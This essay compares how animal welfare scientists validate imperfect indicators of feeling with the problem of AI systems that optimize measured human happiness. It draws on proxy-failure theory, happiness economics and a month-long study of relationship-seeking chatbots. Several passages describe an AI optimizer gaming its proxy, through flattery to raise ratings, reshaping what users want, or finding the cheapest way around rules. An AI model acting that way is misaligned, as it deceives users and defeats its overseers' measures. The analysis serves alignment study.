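# Animal welfare assessment and AI that optimizes measured human happiness: where the comparison fails

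## How scientists judge the welfare of animals that cannot speak

Animal welfare science is a branch of applied biology that measures how well animals fare under different conditions, such as in a crowded barn, after surgery or in a zoo enclosure. Legislators, farmers, certification schemes and shoppers use its results. Its central difficulty is that animals cannot describe how they feel, so scientists use several imperfect signs and look for agreement among them. Designers of artificial intelligence could face a similar difficulty, because an AI system instructed to make people happier would need some measure of happiness, and every such measure is also imperfect. Whether the methods of animal welfare science would help depends on how they work and on the assumptions behind them.

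Some people define "welfare" to include health, or the chance to live naturally, as good for an animal in itself. Many welfare scientists, and the philosopher Browning in *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*, take the narrower view that welfare consists of the animal's pleasant and unpleasant experiences, including their intensity and duration. People who think welfare includes more than experience can still accept that suffering affects it.

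Browning compares several published scores for the quality of life of farm animals. Norwood and Lusk gave broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, a score of +3, meaning that their lives contain more good than bad. Warren gave them −6. A charity that relied on an inaccurate score could spend its money on animals that need it less than others.

### Hidden states and their indicators

Scientists can measure some things directly, such as weight. For others, they use an indicator. Ecologists, for example, judge a forest's biodiversity by the variety of its vegetation because counting every species takes too long, but they could always check that indicator against a full count. No such check exists for feelings, which is why Browning (2019), in the doctoral thesis *If I Could Talk to the Animals*, calls them a hidden target. Browning adds that if a mental state simply is a state of the brain,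 brain imaging might one day count as measuring it directly. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, is less hopeful and holds that even after the most careful testing, animals' experiences will remain private states that scientists can infer but never measure.

A welfare indicator is something observable, such as a lesion, a hormone level or a choice, from which someone infers how an animal or a person is faring. Causal indicators, such as the floor space in a pig's pen, help produce welfare. Effect indicators, such as the level of the stress hormone cortisol in the pig's blood, result partly from it.

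Browning takes the distinction from Bollen and Lennox, who wrote it as two equations. For an effect indicator *Y*,

*Y* = *λη* + *ε*

where *η* is the hidden state, *λ* is how strongly that state moves the indicator, and *ε* is error. For a set of causal indicators *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

*η* = *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + … + *γ*ₙ*x*ₙ + *ζ*

where each *γ* is the weight of one cause, and *ζ* covers error and any causes that nobody has measured.

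Good effect indicators should rise and fall together because one state drives them all, so leaving one out has little effect on the estimate. Causal indicators need not move together. For example, a goat may be well fed but live alone. Leaving out a causal indicator can also ruin the estimate. If an inspector's form has no line for injuries, an injured animal with plenty of food and a soft bed will get a good score even though it is in pain.

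Influence in the equations also runs in only one direction. For example, better food can improve a goat's life, but pushing its ears into the position of a contented goat's will not, and Browning notes that it may annoy the goat.

Farm inspectors more often speak of input measures and outcome measures. *Optimising the selection of welfare indicators in farm animals* describes a shift from inputs, such as the size of an enclosure, to outcomes, such as lameness, because welfare belongs to the individual animal and not just to the system that houses it. The two vocabularies do not match perfectly. Lameness is an outcome because an inspector sees it on the animal, but a sore leg is also a cause of how the animal feels.

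### Testing an indicator against something nobody can see

Validating an indicator means showing that it tracks the state it is supposed to track. Scientists usually do this by measuring both the indicator and the state under a range of conditions and checking whether they change together. They cannot do this for subjective welfare, because it cannot be measured directly. Browning (2023), in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, proposes a four-step way around this problem and illustrates it with an experiment by Briefer, Tettamanti and McElligott (2015), in *Emotions in goats*. The experiment recorded many indicators, including heart rate, calls and tail position, but ear position alone is enough to illustrate the procedure.

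Scientists first have to assume that one indicator, which Browning calls the set indicator, is connected with welfare. Briefer and colleagues assumed that goats feel good when they expect food, and bad when they are frustrated over food or alone. Such an assumption needs support from outside the experiment. Here the support comes from general biology, since goats have to eat and are social animals.

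The next step is to test whether an indicator of the other type shows matching changes. Food and company are causal indicators, so the indicator being tested must be an effect of welfare. The researchers observed the goats in four situations: a neutral one, anticipation of a food reward, food-related frustration, and isolation from other goats. The goats pointed their ears backwards less often when anticipating food than when frustrated or isolated. If the assumption about food and company is right, ear position tracks welfare.

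The third step addresses that "if" by repeating the test on a different assumption. Browning gives three possible explanations for a correlation between food and ear movements. Food might move the ears directly, with no feeling in between, as when a goat turns its ears towards a rattling bucket. It might change some other state, such as excitement, which then moves the ears. Or it might change the animal's welfare, which then moves the ears. Testing company as a second condition makes the first explanation much less likely, because company would have to move the ears by some separate direct route.

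Excitement is harder to rule out, because Briefer and colleagues found that the goats' ears pointed forwards more often when the animals were more aroused. They used heart rate to distinguish arousal from pleasantness. Browning generally advises designing a test to target the particular rival explanation. If that explanation is an unconscious reflex, for example, a mood-altering drug that changed experience but not reflexes would help to test it.

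The goat experiment does this only partly. Its negative situations involved both food and company, but its one positive situation involved only food, so the pleasant end of the scale depends on the single assumption that goats enjoy expecting a meal.

In the last step, researchers use an indicator that has passed to test others. A researcher could use ear position to find out whether a new kind of bedding improves goats' lives, or could check whether a particular call changes with ear position. Briefer and colleagues did not take this step. A mistake about ear position would spread to every indicator checked against it, and Browning advises running more than one test even at this stage.

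### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between welfare indicators is evidence only if they would not all go wrong for the same reason. If three indicators are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in a thousand cases. If one shared flaw causes all their errors, they will be wrong together one time in ten, and the second and third indicators add no information to the first.

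Browning gives the example of an animal whose choices and cortisol level both suggest high welfare. Two such different measures are unlikely to err in the same direction at once, so the animal is probably doing well. But Browning concedes that real tests are not fully independent. Researchers calibrate new techniques against old ones, and two tests may share an unnoticed assumption. The more independent the tests are, the more confidence their agreement can give.

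A more basic worry is that every welfare indicator is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about, and scientists can check it only against other proxies. Browning has two replies. The first is that when an experimenter changes something upstream, such as housing, and several things downstream change in step, a change in welfare is the best explanation. The second is that scientists can rank the measures by how well they have stood up to testing, even without certainty about any one of them. The second reply leaves much of the worry unanswered, because measures that agreed with one another but all failed to track the feeling would also produce a ranking.

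The reply about upstream changes is stronger, because several of the five validation tests Mason describes are experiments, not just observations. Researchers have put zebrafish in the kind of tank the fish avoid when they can, and recorded how much they freeze and keep to the walls. They have taken mouse pups from their mothers early and found that the pups later mouth the bars of their cages more. They have also given rodents anti-anxiety drugs to see whether they spend less time in the sheltered arms of a raised maze. Each test has its own weak point. The zebrafish test is valid only if avoidance reflects a bad feeling, and the maze test only if the drug alters feelings in the way its users think. An indicator that passes several tests therefore deserves more trust than one that has passed only one.

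One of Mason's other two tests compares a new indicator with established ones, and the other starts with evidence from humans. To find signs of nausea in dogs, for instance, researchers looked at what happens in the bodies of people who say they feel sick. So some of the evidence about animals already depends on verbal report, a person's own statement or rating of how they feel.

*Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* notes that scientists still debate whether animals' facial expressions and calls directly reflect their feelings or are signals that evolved for communication and can differ from what the animal feels.

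### What farms can measure today

The Welfare Quality protocol for growing pigs is a many-indicator method in routine use. According to *Temporal dynamics and intra-farm variability of animal welfare indicators in fattening pigs*, an assessor takes 49 measures during a visit. A fixed calculation turns these into scores from 0 to 100, first for 12 criteria, such as absence of prolonged thirst and ease of movement, and then for four principles: feeding, housing, health and behaviour. The farm is then placed in one of four categories, from "not classified" to "excellent".

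Even a thorough protocol falls short of measuring how a pig feels. As of 2026, scientists have no gold standard, meaning a measure of an animal's mental state that could settle disagreements between other measures. Mason concludes that no single indicator is perfect. Weight loss, for example, can reveal suffering in a sick laboratory animal, but an animal that declines fast may be near death before it loses much weight, and fluid build-up can hide the loss.

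Many of the more detailed measures are practical only in research. In a judgement-bias test, scientists teach an animal that one cue brings a reward and another brings something unpleasant. They then present a cue halfway between the two. Animals that have had bad experiences tend to respond as if this cue predicted the unpleasant outcome. Inspectors cannot test a whole barn this way during a visit, and Browning points out that it usually isn't practical even to take individual blood samples on farm visits.

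Existing farm assessments capture positive welfare particularly poorly, and only one of the twelve Welfare Quality criteria names a positive emotional state. *AI for One Welfare*, a paper about software for assessing animals, accepts that the protocol's measures reflect welfare at the level of the farm, but finds that current protocols lack validated indicators of feelings. It also says it is unclear how to combine continuous measurements into a judgement about an animal's quality of life.

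### Liking, wanting and the measure of happiness

Good feelings are also hard to measure, in people as much as in animals, because liking and wanting usually occur together and one can be mistaken for the other. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that distinguished wanting a reward from enjoying it. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. Afterwards, the rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet when the researchers infused a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats still showed the normal expressions of enjoyment,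 such as licking their lips, which human infants also show. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats became keener to pursue and eat food but did not show more signs of enjoying it.

People show the same split. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

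"Happiness" therefore has no single obvious measure. A measure based on what people choose or return to would track wanting. Facial expressions may track liking more closely, though they are effect indicators and need validation like any other. A questionnaire rating might track neither. When these measures disagree, someone has to decide which one matters, and collecting more data will not settle the question.

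An AI optimizer is a system that its developers have trained or instructed to choose whatever raises a given measure. When that measure is a proxy for happiness, the danger is proxy failure, which means the proxy loses its link to the goal once people use it to decide what to reward or select.

Browning designed the validation procedure for animals, so applying it to an AI that optimizes measured human happiness needs its own defence. The many-indicator method seems a good model for such a system because human happiness is also hidden from direct measurement. A system that had to improve people's sleep, choices, expressions and ratings together would have fewer ways to succeed without making anyone happier than one that only had to raise ratings. Three differences could still undermine the comparison. People can say how they feel, which animals cannot. An AI optimizer can change the person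 it measures, including what that person wants and how they answer questions. Finally, the scientists who tested welfare indicators experimented with food, company and drugs, but they were mostly not searching for ways to raise the indicators. They therefore applied little optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely something searches for ways to raise a measure.

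## Three views on using welfare measures as a goal

Writers disagree about how serious a problem proxy failure is for welfare measures. Some hold that better and more varied measures can serve as goals. Others expect almost any proxy to become less reliable once rewards depend on it. A third group, made up of economists, trusts happiness surveys as evidence but does not want governments to maximize the results. None of these writers set out to compare farm animals with people who use AI. They wrote about animal welfare research, chatbots, goal-directed systems in general and national governments, so most of their arguments need some adapting before they apply to an AI optimizer.

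### Better measures can serve as goals

Browning, who proposed the procedure for validating welfare indicators, also examined with the philosopher Walter Veit why animal welfare science had relied so heavily on signs of stress. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, trace this reliance to the field's beginnings in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many scientists regarded talk of animals' mental states as unscientific. Welfare researchers wanted respect, so they aligned themselves with veterinary science and physiology and chose measures that looked objective, such as changes in heart rate and levels of glucocorticoids, the family of hormones that includes cortisol. The dominant definitions of welfare at the time focused on how well an animal copes with its situation, which also made stress seem the right thing to measure.

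The choice then became entrenched as scientists, companies and policymakers responded to ethical concern, shoppers' decisions and the industry's need for public acceptance, all of which favored low stress readings. According to Browning and Veit, many studies compare glucocorticoid levels under different conditions and make recommendations with little discussion of what the levels represent. A low level may suggest that a pig is not frightened, but it does not show that the pig enjoys anything. Browning and Veit also think the focus on stress partly explains why researchers overlooked positive welfare for so long.

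They propose adding indicators that cover what stress measures miss. They think a few carefully chosen measures, each causally connected with a different aspect of welfare, could form a stable set, so they do not expect to have to keep replacing each new measure as it fails. They are confident that other fields can partly overcome proxy failure in the same way, as long as nobody becomes too attached to a single measure.

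This history is better evidence that stress measures were incomplete than that they got worse with use. Cortisol was a poor measure of enjoyment even before anyone relied on it. Browning and Veit give no example of a farm that lowered its animals' cortisol while making them more miserable. Adding indicators is a sensible way to make an incomplete measure more complete, but it may help less against someone who is searching for loopholes.

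A recent proposal for chatbots rests on a similar hope. Developers usually train the large language models behind chatbots partly by asking people which of several answers they prefer and making similar answers more likely. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that this works for tasks such as coding, where someone can judge the result at once, but argue that it works badly for advice about relationships or hard decisions, because the answer people want to hear may not help them. They cite research that found people readily follow personal advice from AI but are no better off for it.

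Their solution is for providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being, meaning how far a conversation supports someone's life over the longer run, which can include discomfort now. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be right on any given day, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and raters who judge one answer at a time would never penalize that effect.

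To catch this kind of harm, developers would contact volunteers days or weeks after a conversation and ask about, for example, regret or progress towards a goal. Larger studies could also use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Anderson and colleagues would first use the follow-ups to evaluate models, and would train on them only where researchers had validated them.

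Training on distant outcomes is hard because the data are scarce and arrive late. Of the methods Anderson and colleagues describe, the one that needs the fewest resources scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. A more demanding method trains a second model to predict the later outcome from the first part of a conversation. Developers could also compare whole conversations by the outcomes people later report, which needs the most resources. Whichever method developers use, Anderson and colleagues want several separate targets, including support, truthfulness and the user's agency, and explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

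Critics might say that such measurement is infeasible because follow-up answers are sparse, biased and private, and that collecting them could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that it is difficult, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits the effects. They ask for minimal data, given voluntarily and with privacy protected. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers current practice, but it does not show that a follow-up rating would keep its meaning after developers had trained a model to raise it.

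A second charge is paternalism, since somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. The proposed answer is to let users choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. A model that disagreed would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or leave the mode. Anderson and colleagues concede that choice does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people, and they want auditors to examine those too.

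In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) make a more ambitious proposal, that human flourishing should become a primary test of whether AI has succeeded. They would measure it along six dimensions, including physical, financial, spiritual and planetary, by combining questionnaires with behavioural and administrative data. Their rules would stop a gain in one dimension from hiding a serious loss in another. They are also more cautious about how the framework is used. They say it is not ready to serve as an AI's reward function because nobody has calibrated its weights or validated it in a field trial.

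### Rewarding a proxy weakens it

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared plague, began paying for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid for tails instead. Residents handed in thousands, and people soon noticed live rats without tails. Some residents bred rats for the bounty and released them when the scheme ended, leaving the city with more rats than before.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this story in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce a general account of proxy failure. A regulator is anyone or anything that pursues a goal by influencing others. Because the regulator cannot reward the goal directly, it rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The agents then produce more of the proxy, whether or not that serves the goal. The same four roles of regulator, goal, agent and proxy fit very different cases.

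| Case | Regulator | Goal | Proxy | Agents | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Rat tails | Residents | John and colleagues |
| Schools | Government and funders | Knowledge and skills | Test scores | Teachers and schools | John and colleagues |
| Social media | The company | Entertainment, for example | Clicks and time spent | Videos and other content | John and colleagues |
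| Animal welfare | Social, institutional and economic pressures | Better lives for animals | Stress markers | Scientists, industry and policymakers | Browning and Veit |

The agents do not have to be people, or to do anything. A company that promotes whatever people watch longest will end up promoting videos that hold attention, although the videos have no intentions. An AI optimizer trained on happiness ratings would fit the same pattern, with possible answers in place of the videos. The table also has no column for the pupil, viewer or animal whose interests are at stake.

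John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators can rarely avoid using proxies. Many goals are impossible to observe directly. Nobody can foresee every consequence of every action, so any measure will leave something out. And to choose consistently between options, a regulator has to rank them, which in practice means putting them on a single scale.

Pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and there are enough different ways to raise it that some do nothing for the goal. Suppose a chatbot's rating goes up by one point when it helps a user sort out a sleep problem, and by two points when it flatters the user. Training that rewards ratings will favour flattery, and the average rating will rise as the help disappears. John and colleagues think such shortcuts are more likely in more complex systems, but say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

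A system that tries enough random variations and keeps those that score best will eventually find the shortcuts, even if no one intends it to. John and colleagues offer addiction as an example. They treat dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value, and addictive drugs raise this signal directly, without the benefits that normally come with it. The brain then overvalues the drug without any intent to cheat. This fits the evidence from Robinson and Berridge that dopamine drives wanting more than liking.

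On this account, a proxy that fails may lose only part of its link to the goal, and several things can limit the loss. Some proxies are hard to fake because they are causally tied to the goal. Regulators may also face pressure of their own. For example, a company that pays bonuses for the wrong thing loses money, and either corrects the mistake or eventually goes bankrupt. Economists have found, in models of pay, that the easier a measure is to distort, the weaker the reward for it should be, which helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

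These limits work less well for welfare. Farm animals cannot switch farms, so pressure on a certification scheme has to come from shoppers, who rarely see the animals. Chatbot users can leave, but those who enjoy flattery may not want to.

When a regulator notices that a proxy is failing, it usually raises the standard or adds a new requirement, and the agents look for a way around that too. John and colleagues call this arms race the proxy treadmill, a term from earlier work by McCoy and Haig. In one of their examples, mothers' bodies once relied on luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic, and mothers' bodies came to require more. Human embryos now make enormous quantities of the mimic, in a form that lasts longer in the blood. Similarly, employers add new tests to job interviews because school grades have inflated.

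Browning and Veit's stable set of indicators directly challenges the treadmill, and their article was published as a commentary on the theory. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), the joint reply by the theory's four authors, separates two problems that commentators had conflated. In open proxy failure, a measure is poor for reasons unrelated to optimization, while in closed proxy failure, optimizing the measure makes it worse. The remedies can be opposites, since relying more on the measure may help in the open case but does further damage in the closed one.

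Browning and Veit class the stress hormones as closed failure. In their account, researchers prefer measures that are easy to communicate, and relying heavily on those measures then fails on whatever they leave out. People see sad cows with low cortisol, tick the box and feel that they have done enough. That may well happen, but such complacency doesn't change how well cortisol indicates stress. On their evidence, the open description fits at least as well.

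On the value of varied measures, the reply gives some ground. John and colleagues accept that using many different measures can reduce the risk of proxy failure or slow it down, since the strengths of one may offset the weaknesses of another. They do not accept that it removes the risk. A regulator that combines its measures into one consistent ranking has built a single proxy out of them. In the simplest case the combined score is

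*S* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ

where each *m* is a measure and each *w* is its weight. If one more point on measure *m*ᵢ costs *c*ᵢ, the cheapest way to raise *S* is to work on whichever measure has the highest *w*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ. That measure may be the one that matters least to anybody's welfare. A rule like the one Ruan and colleagues propose, which forbids serious losses in any dimension, would block the crudest trade-offs. An optimizer could still look for the cheapest way to satisfy the rule.

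Some commentators suggested abandoning a single consistent ranking, which John and colleagues find more promising. Different teams could pursue different measures, partly isolated from one another so that the measures do not merge. A regulator could also replace its measures from time to time, slowly enough for agents to respond to each but too quickly for them to learn how to exploit it. In their reply, John and colleagues cite machine learning research in which several parallel measures, not necessarily consistent with one another, improved performance in changing environments. They still suspect that no strategy will be best everywhere.

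They also recommend relying on people who already care about the goal. Most doctors want to diagnose heart attacks correctly, so a simple checklist helps them and they have little reason to game it. Developers could not rely on such a motive in an AI system they had trained only to raise a happiness score.

### Measure happiness, but do not maximize it

Some of the firmest opponents of maximizing happiness scores are researchers who think the scores are good. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) judge the standard survey question, which asks people how satisfied they are with the life they lead, to be a reliable and valid measure. They point out that people who give high answers smile more, have better health and are less likely to kill themselves. The governments of Britain, France, Germany and China had recently said they wanted to pursue national happiness, as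 Bhutan had done long before. But Frey and Gallus argue that even an accurate national happiness index would stop being trustworthy once a government made it the goal.

One reason is that citizens would answer strategically. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government could claim to be less happy than she is to punish the politicians in power, and a right-wing voter could claim to be happier. Nobody can observe their true state, so only their conscience discourages them from lying. Ordinary errors, such as the effect of the weather on someone's mood, tend to cancel out in a large survey, but politically motivated errors may not, and nobody can predict which way they will push the average.

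The government would also have many ways to raise the index without improving anyone's life. Frey and Gallus list some of them. Officials could leave out prisoners and include tourists, or follow up on missing replies only in prosperous areas. They could change the order of the questions, which affects how happy people say they are. They could also replace the official index with a more flattering one.

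These predictions are based on incentives, and the evidence is stronger for governments than for citizens. Governments have done similar things with other figures. Several European countries used accounting tricks to meet the debt and deficit limits for joining the euro, and governments have stopped counting the long-term unemployed. For citizens, Frey and Gallus offer no survey in which people changed their answers after happiness became official policy. One person's reply hardly moves a national average, so many people may not bother to lie. Someone whose replies go to a personal AI system may have more reason to, because those replies could change what the system does next.

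Frey and Gallus still want governments to measure well-being. They recommend watching many indicators, including income, unemployment, inflation and inequality. Officials can manipulate each of these too, but would find it hard to manipulate them all at once, and observers can spot a distortion when one figure diverges from the rest.

Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and public choice*, raise an objection to maximizing happiness scores that would apply even if everyone answered honestly. They argue that a government that does this treats its citizens as "metric stations", which supply readings while somebody else decides what to do about them. People care about how decisions are made as well as about the results, and Frey and Stutzer argue that having a say contributes to well-being in its own right. Happiness may also not be what someone wants most, as in their example of a single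 mother of several children who puts her responsibilities ahead of her own feelings.

In two of Frey and Stutzer's thought experiments, a government raises the national happiness index by changing the citizens themselves. In one, it induces people to take a happiness pill. In the other, it first lowers their material hopes so that they will be more grateful for whatever they get later. Frey and Stutzer argue that a rule to maximize happiness cannot determine whether such policies are acceptable, because it is based only on the result. They think citizens would have to settle the question by agreeing on a constitution before they know how it will affect them personally.

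Frey and Stutzer would instead use happiness research to improve the processes through which people express their preferences. Researchers can find out which institutions, such as direct democracy, are associated with more satisfied citizens. They can also contribute their results to public debate, where voters and politicians are free to reject them. For example, Frey and Stutzer describe research on West German workers from 1984 to 2004. Moving from the region with the lowest unemployment to the one with the highest lowered the life satisfaction of private-sector employees by 0.56 points on a scale from 0 to 10, even though they still had jobs. Voters can consider this finding without making measured life satisfaction a target.

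A happiness survey can even help citizens keep watch on officials. Luechinger, Meier and Stutzer compared the life satisfaction of government employees and private-sector workers in 38 European and Latin American countries. Depending on the country, government employees were between 5 per cent more satisfied and 3 per cent less satisfied, and their advantage tended to be larger where corruption was greater. The comparison is useful partly because nothing depended on the answers. If ministers cut public salaries wherever officials seemed too contented, officials would have a good reason to understate their satisfaction.

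Political processes have their own proxies. John and colleagues list votes and popularity among the measures that parties pursue at the expense of good government. Frey and Stutzer's argument allows for this, since they assume that politicians are self-interested. They think the legitimacy of political action rests on citizens' voluntary agreement, which measurements of happiness cannot replace. Their defence of democracy therefore does not depend on votes being an accurate measure of welfare.

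### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether verbal reports add a check or another thing to manipulate. Anderson and colleagues put delayed reports at the centre of their plan because regret and progress are hard to observe in other ways. Frey and Gallus regard such reports as easier to distort than most economic statistics, since no observable fact can show that a report is false. This problem hardly arises for animals, because a goat does not know that anyone is judging its welfare from its ears and so has no reason to mislead them.

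The writers also differ in how they treat power over the subject. Anderson and colleagues rely on consent, and their user can always overrule the model. But the model may talk with that user for weeks between consent and the follow-up questions, and it could change what the user counts as progress or regret. Frey and Stutzer's happiness pill raises the same problem in a cruder form. Browning and Veit wrote about animals, so they did not need to consider a subject who could be persuaded.

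Researchers also disagree about how much it helps to test a measure before making it a goal. Anderson and colleagues would validate a follow-up measure and then train on it. Frey and Gallus argue that a measure that was accurate before it became the goal may not be accurate afterwards. One safeguard is a held-out indicator, which people use only for checking and never reward an optimizer for raising. The follow-up measure would serve as one until it was used for training. Browning and Veit predict that their chosen set of measures will remain stable under incentives, but they do not test this.

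Finally, nearly everyone recommends using several measures, but for different reasons. Browning and Veit want to cover aspects of welfare that stress hormones miss. John and colleagues hope to slow proxy failure, but warn that a combined score is still one proxy. Frey and Gallus want outsiders to be able to compare figures and catch a government cheating. If an AI developer added all the indicators to the reward, that might satisfy Browning and Veit, but outsiders would have no independent figures to compare.

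## What changes when the subject can say how they feel

Animals can't tell scientists how they feel, but scientists can offer them choices and record what they pick. These preference tests are usually the closest that animal welfare science comes to a verbal report. Horses, for example, can learn to push a plate with their muzzles to get different amounts of contact with other horses, according to Science Norway, a research news site. How much a verbal report adds depends on what even the best of these tests miss.

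### Asking a horse about its blanket

Many horse owners in northern Europe put blankets on their animals outdoors. Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016), in *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, taught 23 horses to show a handler whether they wanted one. The horses first learned to walk up to a board and touch it, then learned three symbols meaning "blanket on", "blanket off" and "no change". The trainers used rewards, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes a day, and exposed the horses to heat and cold so they could feel the effect of each choice. To pass certain stages, a horse had to get between 8 and 14 trials in a row right. All 23 succeeded within 14 days.

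Rewards could easily have distorted the answers. HowStuffWorks' *Horses Can Be Taught to Communicate With Us Using Symbols* quotes the researchers as saying that, once a change of blanket could itself be a reward, they kept rewarding every choice. If they had rewarded only "no change", the 23 horses might have learned to choose it in any weather, which would have made them seem content.

*The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses* (Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2019) describes 355 later tests with the same horses, at temperatures from −16 °C to 23 °C. Each horse first spent two hours outdoors so that it knew what the weather was like. Below −10 °C, horses already wearing a blanket chose to keep it in 80 per cent of tests, and horses without one asked for one in 90 per cent. Above 20 °C, no horse chose a blanket. Wind and rain made horses more likely to want one, and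 sunshine made them less likely. On a cloudy, still day at −1 °C, all four horses tested kept their blankets, but on a sunny, still day at −5 °C, four of six asked to have theirs taken off.

The people in charge can learn from these answers that they have misjudged what a horse wants. In an earlier survey, 96 per cent of Norwegian and 97 per cent of Swedish owners of warmblood riding horses said they used blankets. In EQUUS's *Training horses to choose their own blankets*, Knut Bøe, one of the researchers, says that horses generally chose to go without a blanket more often than their owners would have wanted. Owners can also leave a blanket off a horse that wants one. In the later tests, horses that arrived without a blanket asked for one 58.6 per cent of the time.

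Some of the horses' answers are hard to interpret. In cloudy weather with no wind or rain, horses that arrived in a blanket were as likely to keep it as to have it taken off at 6 °C. Horses that arrived without one were as likely to have one put on as to go without at −2 °C. At 2 °C, both groups therefore tended to stay as they were. Horses may dislike the fuss of a change, or the air may feel colder to a horse that has just spent two hours under a blanket. The two groups were also mostly different horses, and some of those in blankets had clipped coats. A person could say "I don't mind either way" or "I'd be cold without it", but the horses had no symbol for either.

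Horse Illustrated describes a young horse called Blue that always asked for a change, apparently because it enjoyed making people work. Blue needed extra practice in heat and cold before it connected its choices with its own comfort. Until then, the trainers could easily have misread its requests as complaints about the temperature.

A touch on a board therefore conveys little more than a preference between two options that people have picked. It cannot explain that preference or express a judgement about a whole life, such as whether days under a rider and nights in a stable add up to a good one. If a horse walked away from the boards, nobody would know whether it objected to the training, the blanket or being asked. The researchers asked the owners for consent. Apes can convey more than horses can. Mejdell told HowStuffWorks that the way apes use symbols is like a language and "far more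 impressive". But most welfare indicators come from animals that have learned no symbols.

### What a month of questions revealed

People can answer several questions about one experience, and answer them again as it continues. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) relied on this to study the effects of talking to a friendly AI every weekday for four weeks.

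The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. They trained a steering vector for it, which is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding this vector made the model joke, express feelings and show interest in getting closer to the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The five versions were the unaltered model and models steered at full or half strength in each direction. Written instructions could also have made the model warm or cold, but participants might have overridden them by asking it to behave differently. In simulations, such requests overrode written instructions but not the steering vector.

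The main trial included 2,028 UK adults whose mix of age, gender and race matched the census. Random assignment determined which version of the model each person talked to, whether they discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. A comparison group of another 1,506 people had one session with the AI and, about a month later, answered more questions.

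Participants in the main trial rated the AI on scales from 0 to 100 after every conversation and answered questions about their attachment to it each week. They also completed established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the four weeks. The table compares people who used the relationship-seeking versions with people who used the relationship-avoiding ones.

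| What Kirk and colleagues asked about | How often | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | Every session | +7.4 points | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | Every session | +0.2 points (not significant) | Roughly stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 points | Rose, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
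| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | Weekly | +10.3 points | Fell, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Start and end | +5.8 points | Comparison allows for answers at the start |
| Emotional and social health | Start and end | No discernible difference | Comparison allows for answers at the start |

About half of the narrowing in engagingness came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people gradually finding the cold versions more engaging. Separation distress, the researchers' name for sadness at the end of the week's conversations, grew in every group. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI.

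If the study had taken only one rating, on the first day, the relationship-seeking versions would have come out 11 points ahead and the researchers would have missed what followed. Kirk and colleagues interpret the later answers as liking and wanting diverging. They found the same pattern in 23 per cent of participants, who liked the AI less as time went on but were sadder to stop. For 45 per cent, liking and sadness rose together. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use relationship-seeking AI instead of the relationship-avoiding kind, one more person will show the diverging pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional matters, the estimate is one in 11.

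Being sad that something is over, as people sometimes are when they finish a good novel, is not quite the same as wanting it in Robinson and Berridge's sense, which they use for addiction. Kirk and colleagues reply that novelty also fades in a healthy friendship, but friends come to understand each other better, whereas these participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. The increased intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting, and it depended on repeated use. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking version only once showed no such increase a month later.

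As the trial's one check on behaviour, participants could spend a little extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. They had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 points against 35.9), which is some evidence that the question measured something real. But the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Looking only at this behaviour would have missed most of what the researchers learned from the questions.

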